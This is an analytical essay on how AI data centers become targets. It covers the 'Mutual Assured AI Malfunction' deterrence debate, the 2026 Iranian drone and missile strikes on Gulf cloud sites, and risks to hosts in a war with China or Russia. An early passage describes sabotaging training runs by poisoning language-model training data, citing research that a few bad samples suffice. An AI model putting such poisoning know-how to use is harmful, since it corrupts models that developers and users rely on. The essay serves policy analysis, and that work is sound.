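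In April 2024, hackers linked to Ukraine's security service reportedly wiped 300 terabytes of data at OwenCloud, a Russian data center that served energy, aerospace and telecommunications companies and the military. Rough describes the attack as a response to Russian hacking, including an attack on Ukraine's largest mobile operator. OwenCloud was an ordinary cloud site, and the two countries were already at war, so the case is better evidence of what hackers can do than of what they would risk in peacetime.

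Employees and contractors can do damage that outsiders can't. The American Security Project reports that in January 2026 the body that sets reliability standards for North America's power grid gave insiders the highest threat rating in its assessment. That rating covers only the power system, and nobody has produced an equivalent for AI data centers. US law doesn't require background checks for everyone who works in these data centers.

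An insider could sabotage an AI site without breaking machines. TRENDS Research's *Digital Deterrence Architecture for the Protection of AI Data Centers* (2026) warns that attackers could encrypt the saved copies of a training run, which would make recovery much harder. They could also corrupt the training data. Research cited by Help Net Security found that the number of bad samples needed to corrupt a language model stays nearly constant as the training set grows. The owner might then spend months on a faulty model before noticing. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that Chinese components could also give Beijing hidden ways to spy on or sabotage American AI data centers.

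Undersea cables are the easiest part of the system to damage deniably, because ships often break them by accident. In early 2025, Taiwan detained a cargo ship, the Hongtai, on suspicion of cutting a cable to its Penghu islands, and a court later sent the Chinese captain to prison. The conviction did not establish whether Beijing had ordered the act. The same winter, Sweden seized a ship after a cable to Latvia broke, but released it when prosecutors concluded that the break was not sabotage. Both were general communications cables. Cutting a host country's cables would disconnect foreign users from a site that runs inference, but a training run at the site could continue. Repairs can be slow, and took 49 days after an earthquake near Taiwan broke many cables in 2006.

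Hackers could also use a data center to disrupt its host country's power grid. By controlling when the machines run, they could make a single site's electricity demand jump or fall by more than 100 megawatts, according to the American Security Project, and this could set off failures across the grid. In the months after September 2025, American data centers unexpectedly disconnected from two of the country's main grids. There is no sign that this was an attack, but the disconnections led grid operators to change how they plan for large data centers. A small country's grid would be less able to absorb such a shock.

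### The argument that states will sabotage a rival's AI

The attackers in these cases had familiar motives, such as spying and preparing for war. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published in March 2025, argued that AI projects would give states a new reason to attack. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

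Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain, might be able to disarm or dominate its rivals. If the state lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. A rival would regard either outcome as a threat to its survival, so it would act early, first using covert operations to spoil training runs, then open cyberattacks, and finally physical attacks on data centers. Since every great power would know this, none would dare to try for AI dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

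They think the arrangement would arise naturally but would need maintenance. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) lists four things states would have to do to maintain it: talk to each other and verify what they were told, prepare methods of sabotage, watch each other's projects, and build data centers in remote areas where a strike would spare civilians.

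*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise says that the world may end up with mutual threats of sabotage by default. The precedents it cites are Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear program, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. These cases show that states sabotage technology they fear. But none of the targets could have destroyed the saboteur's country in return, whereas China and the United States could destroy each other.

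### What follows for a host of frontier training

If the theory is right, a host could be attacked for what is being computed on its territory, whatever its own policy. A country that stayed neutral between the United States and China, kept military work out of its data centers and threatened nobody would still be at risk if an American company were training its most advanced model there. The host might not know about the training, because companies rarely tell a landlord what they are running, and a cluster used for routine requests today could be used to train a new model next month.

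A rival that believed the theory would also expect to gain enormously from stopping the project. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how foreign governments might react if the United States seemed about to acquire powerful AI well before anyone else. They could fear that Washington would use it to destroy their independence, and might accept even a risk of nuclear war to prevent that. B would then be so large for the attacker that hardly any threat could outweigh it. A promise to retaliate would therefore do least to deter an attack on the site the protector cared about most.

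The foreign part of an American project may also be the easiest part to hit, since bombing it carries less risk than bombing American soil. A rival whose hacking had failed could strike the hosted site as a warning before attempting anything more dangerous. Following the advice to build in remote areas would save lives in a strike but also make the strike easier to order, which increases the danger for desert hosts.

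The main reason to doubt that a rival would strike a host country's data centers is that the attack might achieve little. Most AI compute is in the United States, so destroying a foreign site would stop a project only if the developer depended on that site. The host is in most danger if it attracts work that the developer can't do elsewhere, but advocates of hosting recommend attracting such work to gain American protection.

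### Would the threat restrain anyone?

Much of the criticism concerns how well rivals can monitor each other's AI projects. AI Frontiers objects that a government can track chips and buildings but may miss better algorithms, which could matter more. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior US officials said they were surprised, as it had used much less infrastructure than American developers. A government could miss such an advance and act too late, or mistake a new cloud service for a race to superintelligence and attack for no reason. In the second case, the host country could lose a site that only ran chatbots. Close surveillance might reduce such errors, but it would also help each side steal the other's work.

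Governments would also have to decide how much AI progress would justify sabotage or attack. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* notes that deterrence needs a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to respond, and finds that MAIM falls short of these conditions. Wildeford and Delaney add that AI can advance in many small steps, none of which seems worth a war. A defender of MAIM replied under their essay that a usable line would be a project in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without human help. That stage would probably last months, long enough for rivals to notice and interfere.

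Events since then have made this line harder to use. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says the first stages of AI speeding up its own development are arguably visible already, because coding agents do so much of the engineering. If companies hand over research to AI gradually, there will be no single day when the line is crossed.

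Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, made the most damaging practical objections in a 2025 response, and Mazarr restated them in February 2026. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he writes that neither China nor the United States could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The threat of a strike also gives states a reason to move fast, because a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could block the strike. And because each side would have to guess when the moment of danger had come, the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

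Mazarr also thinks the nuclear analogy is backward, because MAIM depends on each side being ready to strike first. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain from striking first while the other could still retaliate.

Attacks could also escalate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so even hacking a major AI project could risk nuclear retaliation. Better security would not necessarily reduce the danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became immune to hacking and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of missile strikes.

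Hendrycks still defends the theory. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that capable states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone approved, and that the task is to keep such threats stable. Whether a rival would carry out an attack depends partly on how far behind it expects to fall. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, IAPS's review of the debate, argues that the size of this gap matters more than the date on which someone reaches superintelligence. If Chinese models stay nearly as good as American ones, Beijing has little reason to risk a war.

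Leaders' beliefs about AI also affect the risk of preventive attack. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, set out the conditions under which a state might attack now to avoid being weaker later. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, concluded from their work that teaching policymakers how powerful AI could become might make war more likely. Uncertainty could strengthen the pressure to act early or discourage leaders from taking great risks over an unclear danger, according to *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, RAND's summary of the same research.

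So far, leaders don't seem to be thinking in these terms. Mazarr reports that most accounts of Chinese official opinion describe a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and that a government might take that risk again if it could see a rival's AI improving explosively.

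Preventive action is entering policy debate. The Center for a New American Security's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that officials use a scenario exercise to work out when and how Washington might act to keep China from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks. It also concedes that AGI's arrival might not be observable. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, described the report as suggesting military strikes and called the idea widely criticized. The recommendation is only for an exercise, but the entry shows how easily outsiders can read such planning as a threat.

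The critics have the stronger argument about stability, since such a vague threat of sabotage is unlikely to restrain a determined developer. This should give a host country little reassurance, because a state could still attempt sabotage even if the threat had slowed no one down, and covert methods avoid most of the obstacles to a full military campaign. The fear of nuclear war also protects the Chinese and American homelands more than it protects a country between them.

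### More sites to hit and more places to steal from

The number of possible targets is growing quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that companies and governments will spend almost $1 trillion on data centers worldwide this year, including some $670 billion from the largest American technology companies. The construction is concentrating computing in huge campuses, which the Modern War Institute says will become high-value targets, and also spreading it to new clusters of data centers, which the institute says could change defense planning in the Indo-Pacific.

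Spreading AI research across many sites makes a preventive attack harder. If a developer divides its research evenly among 20 sites, destroying one removes 5% of its capacity, and an attacker has to disable ten to halve it. Attacking more sites also makes it harder for the attacker to stay hidden. If each act of sabotage independently has a 90% chance of remaining untraced, the chance that ten acts all remain untraced is about 35% (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). An attacker that wanted to do serious damage would probably have to accept that the victim would identify it.

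Spreading an AI project across several host countries protects it better against missiles than against hacking, unless the sites use different equipment. The American Security Project says that power units, cooling controllers and fire suppression systems come from a small group of suppliers. A hacker who found a flaw in one product could reach many sites at once, which a missile can't do.

The growth of inference also makes it harder for an attacker to choose targets. The International Energy Agency says AI's energy use has shifted decisively from training to inference, although another study that Brookings cites found the trend unclear. Because some inference serves research, a site that trains nothing may still contribute to the next frontier model. A rival trying to stop that research would have to look beyond a few training clusters and work out which of the many inference sites mattered.

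Running a leading model at more foreign sites makes it easier to steal, because each site must hold the model's weights. A thief needs to succeed only at the least secure site, whereas an attacker trying to destroy the project must hit many. A host that runs inference for a leading American model may therefore be a good target for spies but a poor one for a preventive strike.

Successful theft could reduce the danger of war, because a rival with a copy of the best model has less reason to fear being left behind. But Washington wants to prevent such theft, and if it came to see a host country as a source of leaks, it could limit which models companies ran there. The host would then lose some of the work that was supposed to make it worth defending.

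## The Iranian strikes on Gulf data centers in 2026

The first real test of whether hosting AI compute protects a country came in a war that the Gulf states' protector, the United States, helped start. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several other senior officials. Iran retaliated against the Gulf states, and by the end of the next day it had damaged three Amazon data centers. It has since claimed more hits on American data centers than anyone else has confirmed.

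| Date | Reported target | Confirmed | Claimed or reported only |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Two Amazon sites, Emirates | Amazon: direct drone hits | |
| March 1 | Amazon site, Bahrain | Amazon: damage from a drone strike nearby | Iran: it chose the site deliberately |
| April 1 | Telecom headquarters, Bahrain | Bahrain: a fire at an unnamed company. Amazon: loss of a second zone in April | Press: the telecom company manages Amazon systems |
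| April 2 | Oracle, Dubai | Dubai: debris on the front of an Oracle building | Iran: it struck an Oracle data center |
| July 21 | Amazon, Bahrain | Bahrain: it intercepted Iranian attacks, with no target named | Iran: cruise missiles destroyed the site |

### March 1: two direct hits and a near miss

Amazon did not at first connect the outage with the war. In its first notice, quoted by 404 Media, it said only that "objects" had struck one of its Emirati zones at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time, causing a fire, and that firefighters had cut the power. That was 4:30 p.m. in the Emirates. RUSI says the drones arrived before sunrise, so it may have confused the two time zones.

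A day later Amazon confirmed that drones were responsible. In a notice preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), the company said they had directly struck two Emirati facilities and that another strike had landed close to a site in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage. Amazon did not say whether anyone was hurt.

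The strikes impaired two of Amazon's three availability zones in the Emirates and one of three in Bahrain. Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that the usual backup arrangements failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once.

The strikes took down or degraded about 60 Amazon services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* lists the affected customers as three large Emirati banks, two payments firms, the data company Snowflake, and Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery service. It also reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud company.

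The damaged sites were general-purpose cloud regions. Amazon opened the one in Bahrain in 2019 and the one in the Emirates in 2022, years before the Gulf's big AI deals. The strikes reportedly disrupted storage, databases and rented servers. They are therefore direct evidence about hosted computing, but only indirect evidence about the giant AI campuses that governments hope will protect their countries.

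### Two lists of targets

News reports differ on the length of Iran's target list because there were two lists. On March 11, Tasnim, a news agency with ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, published a list of sites belonging to seven American companies in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the Emirates. CSIS counts 29 sites: six for IBM, five each for Amazon and Microsoft, four for Google, and three each for Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir. Euronews' *‘Enemy technology infrastructure’* (2026) rounds the figure to 30 and shows that some were ordinary offices, including Palantir's in Tel Aviv.

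On March 31 the Guard named 18 companies as targets, rather than individual sites. IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* lists all 18, including Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Oracle, but also JP Morgan, Tesla and Boeing. Quartz describes all 18 as American, although one is G42, the Emirati company behind Stargate UAE. Amazon, whose buildings Iran had already hit, was not on the list. The Guard told the companies' employees to leave their workplaces and people living within a kilometer to evacuate. It said that from 8 p.m. Tehran time on April 1 it would destroy one company's facility for every assassination in Iran.

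### April: Bahrain again, Oracle and the threat to Stargate

On April 1, an Iranian attack started a fire at a company's premises in Bahrain. The interior ministry did not name the company. Business Today's *Iran strike damages Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the strike hit the headquarters of Batelco, a telecommunications company that manages Amazon systems there. Amazon declined to discuss any specific strike, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. Amazon later confirmed that it had lost a second Bahraini zone in April, and with it the whole region, but did not explain how.

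The Guard then announced that it had struck Amazon in Bahrain and an Oracle data center in Dubai. IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* could not verify either claim. Dubai's government first called the Oracle story "fake news". According to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE*, it acknowledged a day later that debris from an interception had fallen on the front of the Oracle building in Dubai Internet City, a business district, injuring no one. Iran may have been aiming at Oracle, but nobody has confirmed damage to an Oracle data center.

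On April 3 a Revolutionary Guard general, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, released a video about Stargate UAE. The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) describes how the video moved from a blurred satellite view of the desert to sharp night-vision footage of the site, with an on-screen boast that nothing stayed hidden from Iran, "though hidden by Google". The general threatened the campus with "complete and utter annihilation", but only if the United States carried out threatened attacks on Iranian civilian infrastructure, including power plants.

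Advocates of hosting expect an AI campus to deter the host's enemies by making them fear the United States, but Iran was threatening the host's data centers to restrain the United States.

There is no public report that Iran hit Stargate UAE. Satellite images suggested in July that construction was continuing, according to Just Security. The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* reported that Khazna, the company building the campus, later said it was still on track to deliver the first 200 megawatts in the last quarter of 2026.

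The site's survival is hard to interpret. Iran may have held back because it feared the American response, as the claim that hosting compute protects a country predicts. But the site had no customers in April, so a strike would not have interrupted anyone's service, and Iran could gain leverage by threatening the site only while it was intact. Air defenses may also have stopped drone attacks that nobody has reported publicly.

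### The ceasefire and its collapse

A ceasefire was in place by April 9, when Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) warned that Iran's technology targets remained active under cover of the truce. The truce did not hold completely. On May 17 a drone started a fire at the edge of the Emirates' only nuclear power plant. The Emirati government called this terrorism but did not say who was responsible, according to Michigan Public (2026).

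In July President Trump declared the ceasefire "over". *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026) reported that by July 21 the United States had bombed Iran on ten straight nights. Iranian news agencies then said that several cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. Neither Amazon nor American or Bahraini officials confirmed the strike, though Just Security treated it as fact. The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian forces claim to strike Amazon data infrastructure sites in Bahrain* notes that Bahrain said only that it had intercepted Iranian attacks.

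Amazon's outage notices could not show whether the missiles hit, because its Bahrain region had been down since April. If they did hit, they probably destroyed little that was still in use. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that Iran presented the attack as revenge for an American strike on the unfinished Darkhovin nuclear power plant.

An attack on a power plant came close to meeting the condition Iran had set in April for destroying Stargate UAE. Iran says it responded by hitting an Amazon site, which was already out of service. The April threat may have been a bluff, or Iran may not have counted an unfinished plant. Either way, if Iran's account of Darkhovin is right, the danger to an American AI project did not stop the United States from attacking.

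The two countries exchanged another round of strikes in September. That month, the Emirates was revising its plans for the five-gigawatt campus, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

### What the strikes destroyed

Amazon gave its fullest account of the damage on September 15, in updates reproduced in Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?* It could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of the three zones in the Emirates, or any data kept only in the Bahrain region. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) highlights Amazon's admission that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its multi-zone services can withstand.

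| | Emirates | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| Zones damaged or disrupted in March | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Further loss | Third zone among those affected by September | Second zone in April, after which the region was unavailable |
| Data Amazon cannot restore | Anything held only in one zone | Anything held only in the region |
| Status in mid-November | Major outage | Major outage |

Amazon's statement concerned access to existing data and equipment, but some headlines went further. Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) reported that several sites could not restart. Amazon said that it was replacing damaged infrastructure in the Emirates and remained committed to customers in both countries. It promised another update on Bahrain in early 2027.

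At the end of April, Amazon expected recovery to take several months. In mid-November, more than eight months after the first strikes, it still listed both regions as having major outages. Recovery was slow for a company with Amazon's money and suppliers, although crews had to work where further attacks were possible.

Most of the data survived because customers had warning. After the first Bahraini zone failed, Amazon urged customers to move their work abroad, and most had done so before the second zone failed a month later. In the Emirates, most customers recovered by restoring backups or copying the data they could still reach. But the database company MongoDB told its customers in *Impaired Cluster Operations* that their systems in Bahrain had stopped and that they could not move or restore them. MongoDB had no way to recover data held only there. Amazon did not disclose how many customers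 lost data, or how much.

The strikes hurt Amazon far less than they hurt the host countries. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business earned $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a record pace, while its Bahrain region was down and its Emirates region was badly impaired. Amazon kept growing despite losing most of two foreign regions. Losses like these carry little weight for an American president deciding whether to fight for a host country, even though they interrupted banking in the Emirates.

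### Why Iran attacked data centers

Iran's explanation changed with each attack or threat. In March the Fars news agency said that Iran had targeted the Bahraini site to learn what role such centers played in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. Tasnim justified the first target list by linking the sites to Israel. The Guard then called American technology companies the main element in planning assassinations. In July it cited revenge for Darkhovin and a campaign to clear the region of radars and air defenses.

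Military use is the reason for the strikes that would matter most in law, and it has the least evidence. The Pentagon uses Amazon's cloud, but *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it is not publicly known whether the strikes affected American military computing. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, said the damaged sites might have held contractors' data and other material unrelated to operations, but not the more sensitive government work. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether any military was using the buildings. Fars's own explanation, that Iran bombed the servers to find out what they were for, supports that view.

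The explanation also doesn't fit the damage well. Fars was describing the site in Bahrain, which a strike landed near, rather than the two Emirati sites that drones hit directly. Iran may have been justifying a lucky near miss after the fact.

American ownership explains more of Iran's choice of targets. The seven companies on the first list were all American, and the second list added a bank, a carmaker and an aircraft manufacturer, which have little in common with cloud companies except nationality. RUSI points out that Alibaba and other Chinese companies also have data centers in the region, and that Iran could have frightened investors by hitting any foreign company. Choosing American ones also put pressure on the US stock market. One exception is the British operator Pure DC, which suffered damage at an Emirati site, but that may have been accidental.

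RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran struck the Emirati sites on purpose. Iran was hitting other Gulf targets fairly precisely at the time, and a Shahed drone can easily hit a building the size of a data center. RUSI suggests that Iran wanted to deter investors, perhaps disrupt military work, and make ordinary people in the Gulf feel the war when their banking apps stopped working.

RUSI adds that the order may have come from Iran's surviving leaders or from a junior commander acting alone, and calls the difference largely irrelevant to the strategic effect. But it matters a good deal for deterrence, because a threat to punish Iran works only if the person choosing the target takes it into account. An officer who has lost contact with the capital may just attack what is on his list.

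The data centers were also a very small part of what Iran attacked. Iran hit airports, hotels and American bases during the same days, and SpaceWar describes a methodical campaign against energy sites from Kuwait to Oman. Iran also nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's crude oil and liquefied natural gas. DW reports that Iran aimed thousands of missiles and drones at targets in the Emirates. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the two direct hits on Amazon's data centers were at most 0.1% of them.

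The evidence suggests that Iran attacked civilian businesses to make the war painful for America's Gulf partners, and that American ownership made the data centers attractive targets. Iran at most suspected that the data centers had military uses, and announcing that suspicion was useful to it.

### What the United States did about it

American forces were already bombing Iran when the drones hit Amazon's buildings, so a separate American response would be hard to detect. No public statement connects any American strike with the damage to data centers. When the bombing resumed in July, US Central Command said it was weakening Iran's ability to attack commercial shipping. American officials did not comment on the cruise missile claim made later that month.

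In March, Emily Harding proposed that Washington treat attacks on critical American companies as attacks on the United States, which shows that it had no such policy when the strikes began. There is no sign that it adopted one afterward. In July, the Emirates gained easier access to American chips, which helped it build more data centers but did nothing to defend the ones it had.

There is also no public evidence that American forces guarded any specific data center. The interceptions on record were part of the defense of whole countries. In early April, for example, the Emirati defense ministry said its own air defenses were engaging Iranian missiles and drones, according to Airwars. Israel sent the Emirates air defenses and personnel because of the two countries' security ties, which were also among Iran's reasons for treating the Emirates as an enemy.

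None of this shows that Washington would ignore an attack on a data center in peacetime, because it had already chosen to fight Iran and did not have to decide whether the servers were worth a war. But Washington could have shown that it cared greatly about them by taking smaller steps, such as issuing a public warning after March 1 or placing a Patriot battery beside the next likely target, and nobody has reported either.

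### Hosts of AI projects and their neighbors

The Gulf states with the largest AI projects did not fare consistently better or worse than the rest. They should have if data centers strongly affected how Iran treated a country.

| State | AI and cloud hosting | Reported or claimed Iranian targets |
|---|---|---|
| Emirates | Amazon region; Stargate UAE under construction | Two Amazon sites, the Ruwais refinery complex, Fujairah energy installations |
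| Bahrain | Amazon region | Amazon, Sakhir Air Base, Salman port |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain's data centers | Ras Tanura refinery |
| Qatar | Smaller AI plans | Ras Laffan gas complex |
| Kuwait | Few AI ventures at home | Energy sites, the American base at Camp Arifjan |

The strikes seem to support only partly the view that hosting AI compute attracts attack. The Emirates had the biggest AI project and suffered the heaviest bombardment. But Bahrain lost an entire cloud region even though it had nothing on the scale of Stargate UAE, and Iran also attacked Kuwait, which had little AI.

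Saudi Arabia is the most useful comparison. In November 2025 Washington approved enough Nvidia chips for Saudi Arabia and the Emirates to each fill a 100-megawatt data center. Yet the March 11 list included no Saudi sites, and CSIS's Joseph Farsakh found that Iran hit Saudi Arabia less hard than the Emirates. Iran evidently did not choose which countries to attack based on their AI ambitions alone. Saudi Arabia may have had fewer prominent American-run targets, since Microsoft's cloud region there was not due to open until November 2026.

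All five states host American forces, which gave Iran a strong reason to attack each of them. The US Navy's Fifth Fleet has its headquarters in Bahrain, and the largest American base in the region is in Qatar. Comparing the five states cannot isolate how much the data centers contributed to the attacks, because there are so few of them and they differ in bases, energy exports and ties to Israel as well as in AI projects. The pattern of strikes does put a rough limit on that contribution. Almost all the missiles and drones went elsewhere, so the Emirates would have faced nearly the same bombardment without any data centers.

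Data centers appear to have been a minor target in Iran's campaign, but a more fragile one than the others. Iran put most of its effort into attacking oil and gas, which did far more to pressure Washington and the world economy. Yet some energy sites could reopen once a fire was out. Falling debris stopped work at the Habshan gas facilities in early April while crews dealt with a fire, whereas Amazon's two regions still had problems in November. Replacing a server also does not restore the records that were on it.

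### How much one war can prove

The Iranian strikes show fairly clearly that a data center can become a target once war begins. Iran hit American data centers on the second day of the war, published the locations of others, and claimed two further attacks in Bahrain. The damage lasted for months, though it may have taken only a few drones to cause.

The case offers less clear evidence about whether hosting prevents war. Critics of the protective claim can point out that Steven Cook promised, a week before the strikes, that no rival would dare to interfere with the Gulf hosts. The hosts' value to American companies did not keep Iran from attacking them, and it brought no visible American response when Iran did. Washington also started the war even though Amazon's buildings were within range of Iranian drones.

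Defenders of Cook's argument can answer that deterrence had already failed. The argument concerned a state deciding whether to provoke the United States. By March 1, Iran had lost its supreme leader and was under American bombardment, so hitting Amazon's data centers added little to the punishment it could expect. The damaged buildings were also older cloud sites, while Stargate UAE, the project that best fits Cook's argument, was apparently untouched by the war.

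The strikes are strong evidence against the claim that hosting deters all attacks, but only weak evidence against the claim that it discourages unprovoked ones. Suppose someone began by giving hosting a 50% chance of being protective, and thought that without any protective effect Iran had a 90% chance of hitting a data center in such a war. If protection meant that no rival would dare attack, the chance of a hit should have been perhaps 5%, so the strikes should lower that person's confidence from 50% to about 5% (0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.90)). If protection meant only that hosting discourages unprovoked attacks, the chance of a hit was still perhaps 80% once Washington had started the war, so confidence should fall only to 47% (0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.90)). The numbers are invented, but any reasonable ones give the same contrast.

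The strikes therefore refute the stronger claim, which governments found attractive, but barely affect the weaker one, which still lacks evidence. Iran had not attacked a Gulf data center before the war, but it had many other reasons for restraint then, just as China has had over Taiwan.

Even the modest version would have helped the Emirates and Bahrain only a little. It covers attacks that an enemy starts on its own initiative, but the danger to these two countries came from a decision made in Washington and Jerusalem. A host can judge how likely its neighbors are to attack it, but has much less say over when its protector will attack one of them.

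## Hosts in a war with China or Russia

The Gulf states had no defense treaty with the United States, and Iran had no nuclear weapons. A war with China or Russia would be between nuclear powers, and most of the hosts within Chinese or Russian reach are American allies. These countries already face some danger and have some protection, so the effect of hosting a data center depends on how much it adds to each.

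### Four facts about each host

| Host | Defense treaty with the US | US bases | Distance from the likely attacker | AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes | Many | Within range of Chinese and North Korean missiles | Commercial cloud; two 500-megawatt projects under discussion |
| South Korea | Yes | Many | Borders North Korea | Korean AI projects and commercial cloud |
| Australia | Yes | Pine Gap and access to Australian bases | Thousands of kilometers from China | Mainly inference in foreign-owned sites |
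| Taiwan | No | None | About 130 kilometers from mainland China | New AI data centers in the south |
| Norway, Sweden, Finland | Yes, through NATO | Access to local bases | Finland and Norway border Russia | Very large commercial campuses |
| Britain | Yes, through NATO | Air and intelligence bases | No land border, but within missile range | Commercial cloud and AI sites |

A defense treaty with the United States limits how much protection hosting can add. If a treaty and bases already make an American response 90% likely, a data center that made the response certain would raise an attacker's expected punishment by only a ninth. If the chance is 30%, hosting could in principle more than triple the expected punishment, but Washington has chosen not to promise to defend such countries.

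A data center adds less danger to a country that already hosts American military bases than to one with few other targets. An enemy at war with the United States has reasons to attack American airfields in Japan whether or not there are American servers nearby.

### What Chinese and Russian military writing says

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), has published work that supports attacking information systems in general. According to a summary by the defense outlet IMR Media, PLA writers argue for hitting an enemy's command and logistics networks early in a conflict to disrupt its decisions and movements. PLA studies also discuss warning strikes on selected military, political and economic targets as a deterrent.

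PLA authors increasingly count AI among the things that decide wars. Jamestown Foundation's *New Emphases in the PLA's Operational Centers of Gravity* examines an October 2025 article that gives priority to forces built around information systems. A Chinese military researcher writing in the People's Daily used AI as an example of such forces. Jamestown cautions that the October article does not necessarily mark a change in PLA thinking as a whole. Liu reports in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* that the PLA's newspaper called the war with Iran the first in which AI was used throughout the cycle of operations.

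None of this shows a plan to bomb American data centers in Japan. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) infers such a risk, calling it plausible that states will target the data centers that train and run military AI, and compares them to the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists. It also suggests that an enemy could more cheaply stir up local anger at data centers and the power and water projects they need. But according to The Intercept, the Pentagon's known cloud sites are in the United States, including Oracle's in Chicago, Phoenix and Virginia. An enemy trying to hit American military AI would have more reason to target those sites than a commercial one in Osaka.

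Two attempts to identify what China would likely attack emphasize targets other than data centers. The Washington Times (2022) describes a Mercatus Center study that drew on Chinese data and found hundreds of potential targets, including the stations where undersea cables come ashore. CSIS's *Cyberattack on Civilian Critical Infrastructures in a Taiwan Scenario* infers that Chinese hackers would most likely attack electricity, pipelines, railroads, and logistics and communications networks, because American forces need them to deploy. Attacks on any of these could still disrupt a data center.

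Russian military theorists have written about a "strategic operation for the destruction of critically important targets", meaning long-range strikes on an enemy's military and economic infrastructure to break its ability or will to fight. Large data centers would fit that description, but the concept is older than the AI boom. Russia's conduct is more informative. Microsoft reported in June 2022 that an early Russian cruise missile attack had targeted a Ukrainian government data center. The Strategist's *Cloud infrastructure is now critical for defence*, part of a series that Microsoft supported, recounts how Ukraine moved its core government systems to cloud providers abroad.

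Russia bombed government servers in Ukraine, but there is no public report of a Russian missile strike on the foreign data centers that took in Ukraine's systems. Fear of NATO is the obvious explanation for why Russia apparently didn't attack those in NATO countries, though it may also not have known where they were or may have expected backups to make a strike pointless. If fear was the reason, the host countries were safe because of an alliance they already belonged to.

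### What wargames have tested

Wargames show what players do under a scenario's assumptions, which may differ from what governments would do. CSIS ran 26 games about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. *Lights Out?* (Cancian and Heginbotham) concludes that China could do serious harm, especially by attacking Taiwan's energy supply, but that any blockade creates pressure to escalate. Defense News (2025) reports that in the five games where players chose their moves freely, most seemed reluctant to escalate but still made small escalations as signals. Their opponents responded, and naval forces fired on each other in every game.

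Other games have looked at infrastructure more closely. In August 2024, the US Naval War College invited hackers and infrastructure specialists at two security conferences in Las Vegas to spend three hours looking for weaknesses in Taiwan's infrastructure. Thomson, a journalist at The Register, writes that in the game's scenario China tries to cripple that infrastructure before invading in 2030. The U.S. Naval War College's *Cyber & Innovation Policy Institute Holds Multilateral Undersea Infrastructure Wargame* describes a March 2026 game with about 20 participants, including Australian scientists and members of Japan's armed forces. One finding was that countries in the region could make cable sabotage harder by acting together.

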